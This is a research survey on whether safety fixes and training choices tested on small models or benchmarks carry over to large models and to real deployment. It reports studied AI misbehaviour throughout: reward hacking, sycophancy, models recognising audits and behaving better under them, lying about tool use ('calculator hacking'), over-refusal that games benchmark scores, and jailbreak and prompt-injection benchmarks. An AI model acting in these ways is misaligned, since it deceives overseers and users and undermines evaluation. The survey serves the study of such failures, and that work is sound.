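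The hidden benchmarks also stayed close to the original problem, because the researchers required each one to test the same mechanism as the optimised benchmarks. The deception result, for example, covers lying under pressure. The researchers consider lying on instruction a different mechanism, and say that a fix for one need not fix the other.

The capability checks were fairly loose. Scores for following instructions fell after the fixes for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, although Anthropic writes that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. These drops passed the check because 200 test prompts could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

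### Optimising a single benchmark

The researchers also gave agents only one benchmark to improve. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

They repeated this with three jailbreak benchmarks, each optimised by a separate team of eight agents. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's best method on three refusal benchmarks the team had not used, the average score changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is consistent with Desai and colleagues' finding that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently.

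A method could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing too much. On HarmBench, methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted methods.

Several benchmarks together are a better target than one, but only up to a point. The researchers ranked all the accepted deception methods by benchmark score and audited four of them on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The model scored 7.5 before training, 8.1 with a method at the bottom of the ranking, 5.4 with one near the middle and 5.7 with the top-ranked method. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 before training to 2.5 with the middle-ranked method and 2.1 with the top-ranked one. In both cases, the middle-ranked method achieved most of the audit improvement. Goodhart's law could explain this, or these small models may not be able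 to get much safer in half an hour of training. Four audited methods per failure are too few to tell.

### Searching directly on a large model

The last part of the August study reversed the roles, with Claude Sonnet 5 looking for ways to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

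This result is remarkable for so little data, but it doesn't test transfer, because the agent searched on the large model itself instead of starting from a method found on a small one. The 65% also comes from the same kind of Petri audit that the agent optimised for, with no separate hidden benchmark. Anthropic's own training had to cover much more than these ten failures. The Claude Sonnet 4 trial did start from a method found on small models, and this result doesn't remove the doubt that trial left about transfer. It does suggest that developers could avoid the problem by repeating the search on the model that needs fixing.

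Similar week-long searches on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters improved all ten audited dimensions at once. In the smaller model, the best accepted attempt scored 21.6 on a combined scale. The highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0 but was rejected because it refused more harmless requests than the untrained model. Of the 73 rejected attempts, 69 failed this check. Without the check, the audit would have selected a much less helpful model.

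### Consistency training

For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals involved training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This is close to consistency training, which Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Consistency training uses pairs of prompts, such as a clean prompt that asks for 2 + 2 and a wrapped prompt that adds that the user likes the answer 5. One version trains the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with its recorded answer to the clean one. The other trains the model so that its activations on the wrapped prompt resemble those on the clean prompt.

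Nobody has to write the right answers, so the data stay up to date when the model or the developer's rules change. Irpan and colleagues built their jailbreak training data from one benchmark, HarmBench, and tested on others, with a mix of familiar and new jailbreaks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were:

| Training | Successful attacks, ClearHarm | Successful attacks, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
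| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Matching answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Matching answers gave strong protection on new benchmarks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak requests. Some other training settings reduced helpfulness less but also gave less protection. The sycophancy training used three sets of questions, and the test used a fourth, MMLU. Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's wrong answer 79.5% of the time after training on answers and 80.1% after training on activations, up from 67.8%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash already resisted 86.0% of the time, and neither method raised this above 89.2%.

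*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) tested whether training against one failure also helps with others. Training Gemma 3 27B to match answers on jailbreak data also reduced its sycophancy. The same method was used to train the model to resist a list of facts that leads it to adopt Hitler's persona. It then stopped adopting any of the 44 personas tested, 43 of which were absent from its training. In other models, the method nearly eliminated misbehaviour that an inoculation prompt still triggered, and it also worked on paraphrases of that prompt.

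The three methods that match internal values transferred well between two failures but did worse on a third, in which Gemma models write increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting their work. Training on this problem with these methods made the distress worse and weakened refusals of harmful requests.

### When consistency makes a model worse

Consistency training teaches a model to treat wrapped prompts the way it already treats clean ones, even when it misbehaves on the clean ones. If a model misbehaves on 10% of clean prompts and 60% of wrapped ones, perfect consistency would lower the wrapped rate to 10%. If it misbehaves on 80% of clean prompts, the wrapped rate would rise to 80%. To avoid copying misbehaviour, Irpan and colleagues kept a jailbreak example only if the model refused the clean request.

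Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens in models that already misbehave. They report 602 runs on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first planted one of four failures, then applied one of seven consistency methods. Five of these use no paired prompts. In one, for example, the model writes several answers and trains on the one it is most confident in, and in another it trains on its own revised drafts. The table gives the average change in misbehaviour for the two paired methods, in percentage points, and the share of runs that improved across all the methods:

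| Planted failure | Matching activations | Matching answers | Runs that improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 | 72% |
| Reliance on a misleading cue | +9.5 | −13.2 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 | 25% |

The sycophancy result appears to contradict that of Irpan and colleagues, who used the same two paired methods. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how sycophantic the models were before consistency training. Their models often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, so training spread the fault, while the models in the earlier study mostly answered clean prompts well. A comparison of Llama models supports this explanation. Consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in models without chat training and changed it by −0.2 points in the chat-trained versions.

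The effect of the methods that don't use paired prompts is harder to predict. Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increases misbehaviour if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and reduces it if they are less likely to be. In practice, the score was only weakly related to misbehaviour. Training on a single answer, with no selection, reduced reward hacking by about as much as selecting from several, so most of the reduction seems to come from training the model on its own new answers. Selection or revision does seem to matter for sycophancy, because training on one unselected answer changed it by −0.7 points, while training on revised drafts changed it by +7.8.

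They also suggest that consistency removes unstable behaviours and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while attempts at reward hacking vary widely. As evidence, they found that training answers from an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this compares two models on the same prompts, while the theory is about one model on different versions of a prompt. Before training, a developer could measure whether a model's behaviour is stable across those versions.

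The direction of the effect may also depend on model size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, consistency training increased reward hacking and eliminated emergent misalignment. These results come from single runs, but they are a reason to repeat the test at the intended size. As a side effect, models also became more compliant with harmful requests, although none of the planted failures was specifically about such requests. The average score on StrongREJECT, which tests this compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

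### Training on written principles

Consistency training's only standard for a good answer is the model's own behaviour. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the developer's written policies instead. It trains a reasoning model to recall these policies as it reasons and use them to decide whether to help, refuse or give a safer answer. In principle, this could transfer better than training on examples alone, because a rule also applies to cases that no example covers.

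*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that such models resist jailbreaks better and also refuse fewer harmless requests, so they have not simply learned to refuse more. It also argues that reasoning can still lead to manipulative or harmful answers if the model's underlying drives are bad. A model may also cite a policy to justify what it would have done anyway.

To test whether a model has learned a principle, researchers need new situations in which the principle and the model's training examples imply different answers. The target behaviours in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) suggest some of these situations. For example, when a user asks for the strongest case for a position the model doesn't hold, as an exercise, the model should make it without treating this as dishonest. When it withholds information, it should admit this instead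 of claiming not to know. A model trained on examples of correcting false statements might refuse to write a debate speech, which would show that it had learned something narrower than honesty.

The winning deception method in the August study builds such a contrast into the training data. Some examples contain a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and others contain the true one in otherwise identical text. The model learns to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. Without the true examples, it could do equally well by contradicting whatever the text claimed.

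### A changed disposition or better test performance

A fix that works on a hidden benchmark may have changed what the model tends to do, or only what it does in situations that resemble a test. Under Voudouris and colleagues' account of dispositions, evaluators can tell which by varying both the conditions that should affect the model's behaviour and those that shouldn't. A model that has become more honest should stay honest when lying would be more advantageous, when the question comes up during agent work, and when nothing suggests a test. It should still argue for a position when asked to. If training has only taught it to recognise pressure phrases, it should fail when the pressure takes a new form.

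A model might behave well only when it recognises an audit. In their searches on the two large open models, Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore rejected methods that increased visible signs of this evaluation awareness. Both models showed almost no such signs before training. The check relied on what the models wrote, so it would miss a model that recognised an audit without mentioning it.

Developers often train a model further after fixing a fault, so it would also be useful to test whether the fix lasts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether their gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An experiment could start with a repaired and an unrepaired copy of the same model, train both on the same unrelated task, such as programming, and audit them at intervals. The unrepaired copy is needed because the new training could make a model safer or less safe. A second version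 could slightly reward the original fault, for example by giving higher scores to programs that exploit weak tests, to see how quickly it returns in each copy.

If the fault returned after training on the new task, the repair might have been shallow, but enough training can also remove a genuine disposition. If the repair lasted, the new task might simply never have affected it, and a narrow habit can last as long as a broad one. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the varied tests after the further training, including prompts that resemble the data that caused the original fault. Changes made in pretraining have to persist even longer, through all of a model's later training.

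## Pretraining data and training settings chosen on small models

Pretraining a large model costs too much to repeat for every choice of data and training settings, so developers test the choices on small models and use the best ones for the large model. They usually compare choices by loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token that comes next. Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model whose loss is 0.1 nats lower assigns about 10% more probability to the correct token on average.

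### Keeping the learning rate the same as a model gets wider

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. If it is too low, the model learns slowly, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. The best value normally depends on the network's width, which is the number of values each layer computes. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang and colleagues widened an image classifier from 256 to 8,192 and found that its best learning rate changed about tenfold. The narrow network's best rate gave very bad results in the widest one, or made training fail.

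Each value in a layer is a weighted sum of values from the layer before. Suppose the width is 256, so that each sum has 256 inputs, and each input has size 1. The initial weights are random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of the width. Weights with a standard deviation of 1/√256, or 0.0625, keep the sum's size at about 1. But a training step moves the weights in directions related to the inputs, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. Adam, a common training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. At a rate of 0.001, one step can change the sum by 256 × 0.001, or 0.256. At width 8,192, the same step can change the sum by 8.2, about eight times its size. Dividing the learning rate by 32 brings the change back to 0.256.

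Yang and colleagues' scheme, maximal update parametrisation (μP), applies this reasoning to each group of weights. Going from width 256 to 8,192 with Adam, the rules are:

| Weights | Spread of initial weights | Learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden | Divided by √32, from 0.0625 to 0.011 | Divided by 32, from 0.001 to 0.00003 |
| Output | Divided by 32, from 0.0625 to 0.002 | Divided by 32, from 0.001 to 0.00003 |

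Input weights keep the same learning rate as the network gets wider, because the number of inputs doesn't grow with width. Lowering a single rate for the whole network would therefore leave a wide model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input) almost untrained.

Under μP, a developer tunes one base learning rate, and the rules convert it for each group. A given base rate then changes the network's computations by about the same amount at any width, so the best base rate stays nearly fixed. The loss keeps falling as the network widens, so the large model is still worth training. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) explains that transfer is useful only if the best rate settles fast enough compared with the loss.

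Yang and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model had a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. The rerun mistakenly used a different kind of attention and lower numerical precision, so better settings may not explain the whole difference in loss.

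The original theory explains only part of why this works. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that the theory's assumption about how updates line up with inputs holds only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, wide and narrow networks need updates of the same size relative to their weights, but μP makes them smaller in wide networks. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, corrects this. Late in training, the relative size of the updates depends on the learning rate multiplied by the decay setting, so if μP divides the rate by 32, multiplying the decay setting by 32 cancels the effect. In models with up to a billion parameters, the best learning rate transferred well with this adjustment, but transferred poorly without it on longer runs. μP itself mostly made the start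 of training gentler, which a longer warm-up could largely replace.

### Depth, batch size and training length

μP's theory covers width only. *Don't be lazy* (2025) shows that the best learning rate still shifts under μP when a model gets more layers. Its remedy, which Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, refined at Apple, reduces what each layer adds to the running total:

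new total = old total + (layer's output) / m^α

Here m is the factor by which the number of layers grows. With α = 1 and four times as many layers, each layer contributes a quarter as much. *Don't be lazy* reports unstable learning rates with α = 0.5, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that both 0.5 and 1 worked and could not fully explain the difference. Without such a correction, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) took μP settings from a 12-layer image model trained on a small dataset and used them on a larger dataset. The settings worked for wider models of the same depth but not for a much deeper one.

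For batch size (the amount of data per step) and training length, Mlodozeniec and colleagues use

new rate = old rate × √(growth in batch size / growth in training data)

With 64 times as much data and the same batch size, the rate falls by a factor of eight. If the batch also grows 64-fold, the rate stays the same, though they expect this to fail for very large batches. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses a cube root for training length, which would reduce the rate only by a factor of four. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) includes a fourth-root rule for batches that grow with the square root of the data. In that case, the Apple formula also reduces the rate by a factor of 2.8. The square-root and cube-root rules disagree, and there may be no universal exponent. Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite earlier work that found exponents from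 0.3 to 0.7, depending on model size.

A learning rate chosen on short training runs can be too high for longer ones. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) tested a 1.24-billion-parameter model that combines attention with another kind of layer. The best base rate was 1.5 after 2,000 steps but 1.0 after 20,000, and using 1.5 for the longer run raised the loss by 0.289 nats. A small model trained for 20,000 steps also did best at 1.0, so the best rate transferred across width but not training length. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) found the same pattern in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. At each amount of training data, the best rate was nearly the same for models with 5.6 and 20.7 billion parameters, but it gradually fell as the data grew.

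Settings tuned on a small model can also help a larger one, but by less. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate settings for 13 types of component in a 50-million-parameter model. A model with one shared set of settings needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. When they applied both sets to a model with about a billion parameters, the version with shared settings needed 1.32 times as much training. They don't know whether the separate settings transferred imperfectly or whether separate settings matter less in large models.

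### Rankings of training data

Choosing data is harder than choosing a learning rate, because no theory predicts how the best text changes with model size. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict which text is best for a larger one. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten question-answering benchmarks. Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better collection in about 80% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. Some of the errors were probably near ties, since retraining a billion-parameter model with a different random seed could change its accuracy by a couple of points. Eight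 methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better for the same compute.

The average hides large differences between benchmarks. Tiny models were enough to predict results on the easier ARC questions, while results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were close to unpredictable until the large models were partly trained. Small models give better predictions on benchmarks where scores differ widely between collections and change little with retraining. Magnusson and colleagues improved the predictions on some benchmarks by recording the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer, instead of whether it chose that answer. This raised the share of correct choices between collections from little better than guessing to about 80% on two programming benchmarks, but didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

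Ordinary loss cannot fully replace such scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses the DataDecide models, notes that loss on generic text correlates poorly with task results. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) develops a different score for ranking the same 25 collections using models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

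Some wrong rankings come from the way researchers train the small models. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a popular collection with a version from which more duplicates had been removed. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which of the two gave the better small model. They explain this with an approximation for one training step:

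change in loss ≈ −ηa + η²b/2

Here η is the learning rate, a is how well the step's direction suits the test text, and b is the curvature of the loss along that direction. Suppose collection A has a = 1 and b = 10, and collection B has a = 0.8 and b = 4. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0078. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.06, so B now looks better.

Large training runs usually use settings tuned to their data, so Wang and colleagues wanted small models to predict the best loss achievable with each data collection. They trained the small models at a tiny learning rate, where the second-order term in the change in loss hardly matters. Models trained this way perform poorly, but their ranking of the collections is more useful. Across 23 collections, the rank correlation between a 125-million-parameter model and tuned billion-parameter models rose above 0.95.

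Other reversals are real effects of scale that a better learning rate won't remove. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered sample was the worst choice with little compute, but it became the best for models with at least 330 million parameters after enough passes through the data. A 15-million-parameter model showed no sign that the unfiltered sample would ever beat most of the filtered ones. Large models even learned from documents with shuffled words, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

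This result applies when a developer has more compute than text and repeats the data many times. DataDecide kept a fixed ratio of 100 training tokens per parameter, so it could not detect such a reversal. When data are scarce, even a small change in model size can reverse which setting is better. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that a 35-million-parameter model did better with 36 passes through a Wikipedia-based dataset than with 24, but an 80-million-parameter model did better with 24, by 0.139 nats.

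### Text about how AI systems behave

Developers could also choose pretraining data to make a model safer. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether pretraining on text about AI systems affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

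Their test has 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer two actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can give it either the developers' goals or its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any chat training:

| Pretraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
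| Documents about bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

The invented documents covered the same situations as the questions from articles. Tice and colleagues wrote none for the textbook questions, to check whether the effect extended to new situations. They also averaged each result over eight prompt formats, with the answers in both orders, and report validating the questions with GPT-5.2. These checks make it unlikely that the fall to 6% and 9% comes from memorised answers or a preference for the first option.

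They don't show that the test predicts what a model would do as an agent. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from texts about AI safety, in the same two-choice format. Random choices would produce a rate of 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that bad examples made the model worse. Its choices may just have become more random.

After identical chat and preference training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about good conduct. The model pretrained on text about bad conduct also did better than the one with ordinary pretraining, so a developer who ranked the data before chat training would have put these two models in the wrong order. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can correct a behaviour more easily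 when the pretraining data contains more of it.

The work described above tested only one model size, with one run per condition. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, provide a limited test across sizes. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents, each evaluating the preceding text against a written set of principles. One version of each model received the comments throughout pretraining and another only near the end. On two-choice dilemmas that the training never targeted, the version with comments throughout made fewer risky choices. The difference was about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion.

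A developer who saw only the smaller model might reasonably have chosen the cheaper late insertion and lost most of the benefit in the larger one. However, the comparison covers only two model sizes, and the amount of training data also changed between them, so it can't establish a trend. Late insertion was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks. The advantage of early insertion depended on chat training that used the same kind of comments.

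Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding documents only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After chat training, the misalignment rate was 15.2% with late insertion and 13.2% with documents throughout. Their documents described many of the situations in the test, whereas Minder and colleagues tested values in situations unlike the training data. Generalising to unfamiliar situations may require earlier or broader training. The studies also used different kinds of text, so they don't show when developers should add such text.

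### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering can also keep a model from learning something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their stronger filter discarded the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The filtered models did badly on a test of knowledge related to bioweapons and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

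In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured how the effect of filtering training data changes with model size. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens. With medical tokens removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both effects grew with model size. The factor of 7,000 is probably an extrapolation, since compute should vary by less than a thousandfold across these model sizes. Even so, the difference between the two methods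 is large.

Rathi and Radford used loss for this comparison because the smaller models were too weak for medical exams to show any effect of filtering. They could confirm the effect directly at 1.8 billion parameters, where the filtered models scored close to chance on two exams.

These results fit those of Mohri and colleagues better than the titles suggest. In both studies, larger models could learn more from the text that a filter removes. So as models grow, a quality filter hurts performance more, and a filter for dangerous knowledge becomes more effective. But larger filtered models needed less further training, as a share of their original training, to regain the missing knowledge, although the effects of filtering still lasted longer than those of a leading method for removing knowledge after training. A filter's effect on loss is therefore not enough to predict how hard the filtering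 will be to undo in a larger model.

### Why propensities are harder to choose on small models

Loss gives researchers a measurement at every token, changes smoothly with model size and works even in very small models. Propensity tests have none of these advantages. A small model may choose the aligned action half the time because it can't interpret the situation, and that result doesn't show which action a larger model trained on the same data would tend to choose. Repeated runs also take a lot of compute. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours to pretrain each model. Testing 25 data collections with three runs each at that size alone would take 1.5 million GPU-hours, compared with about 820,000 for all of DataDecide.

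Researchers could reduce the noise by recording the probability that a model gives to the aligned action, as Magnusson and colleagues did with correct answers. A smoother score would make small differences easier to detect, but it would not make the two-choice test a better guide to behaviour. Chat training could also still change how the models rank, as it did with the documents about bad conduct. For learning rates, developers can check a prediction against the larger model's loss, which is what pretraining is meant to reduce. For a comparable test of safety data, researchers would train models of several sizes under the same four conditions, give them all the same chat training, and compare their conduct in tasks where they can act as well as answer.

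## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

Most of the studies so far check one test result against another. To find out whether a result predicts behaviour in use, researchers need evidence from real users, real systems or something close to them. Five kinds of evidence are available:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations replayed with a new model | How often the model will misbehave in familiar kinds of conversation | New uses, and failures too rare for the sample |
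| Logs of a system in use | How often known kinds of misbehaviour occur | Whatever the monitor misses |
| Incident reports | That a failure can happen | How often it happens |
| Randomised trials with users | What access to AI changes for people | Other models, people and tasks |
| Outside review | Whether a developer's evidence supports its claims | Whatever nobody has measured |

### Replaying real conversations

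OpenAI has predicted how often a new model would misbehave and then compared the predictions with the model's behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and, after release, graded the new model's real replies in the same way. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

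The main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed these predictions after its release but before they looked at its rates in use. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× |
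| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

The prediction for lying about tools was almost exact, although the rate had tripled since GPT-5.2. Over three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation is easy to achieve, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

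Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been about as accurate overall as replay. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so it is mainly useful for warning of changes. It predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content over the three releases. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted the direction of 7.

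Calculator hacking is when a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. To find out why the prediction was so far off, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any gap between these results and the real rates must come from differences between the replay system and the real product. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect that a mismatch in how they generated replies, which they have since fixed, caused the gap.

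Replay can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. An automated audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. The study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data. Because the same grader scored the replies before and after release, the scores could agree even if the grader missed some misbehaviour.

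Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Most predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agent work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat is mostly short chats, so it contains few of the situations in which these failures arise.

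Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies, and the ranking nearly matched the one from Petri, which audits models in invented high-stakes scenarios (a rank correlation of 0.97 over 11 models). They don't know whether the rankings match because behaviour in ordinary chats is informative about high-stakes behaviour, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults such as made-up facts.

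Agent work is harder to replay because the new model may call tools that the old one never used, and letting it act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with the company's coding agent. A judge model then tried to tell which of two sessions was real and which was simulated. It initially chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator could use the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. Realistic tool responses should improve predictions, but they don't show that predictions for a new agent are accurate.

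### What a clean test rules out

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. More generally, suppose a test of n independent conversations finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

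For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 clean conversations, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million conversations a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean conversations. Even then, the bound applies only to conversations like those in the test, and only to failures that the grader would recognise.

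Detecting new kinds of failure takes larger samples, because one odd reply may not attract attention. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice a new kind of misbehaviour in their audit once it had occurred ten times. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies, they could therefore rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, which is several times the 0.0004% that the 3/n rule would give.

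### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Researchers can learn more from a small sample of prompts if they measure how close each one comes to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this with the elicitation probability, p, the chance that a given prompt produces the bad behaviour. They found that the highest values of p grow predictably with the number of prompts. Each time that number is multiplied by ten, −log p for these highest values falls by a roughly constant factor.

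For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 0.2% and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the sample.

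They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The prediction was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, was too low 72% of the time.

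These checks extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, far less than the step to billions of real queries. Most of them also measure the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. The test prompts came from the same source as the prompts used for the forecast, so the results don't show what happens when users change their behaviour.

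*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the elicitation probability itself with less computation. Testing only one answer to each prompt can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

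Their method, importance sampling, draws answers from a copy of the model that they have steered towards harmful behaviour, then corrects for the steering:

estimate = average of h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, P(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, and Q(x) is the steered copy's. Suppose half of 500 answers from the steered copy are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. Without steering, 500 answers would most likely include no harmful ones.

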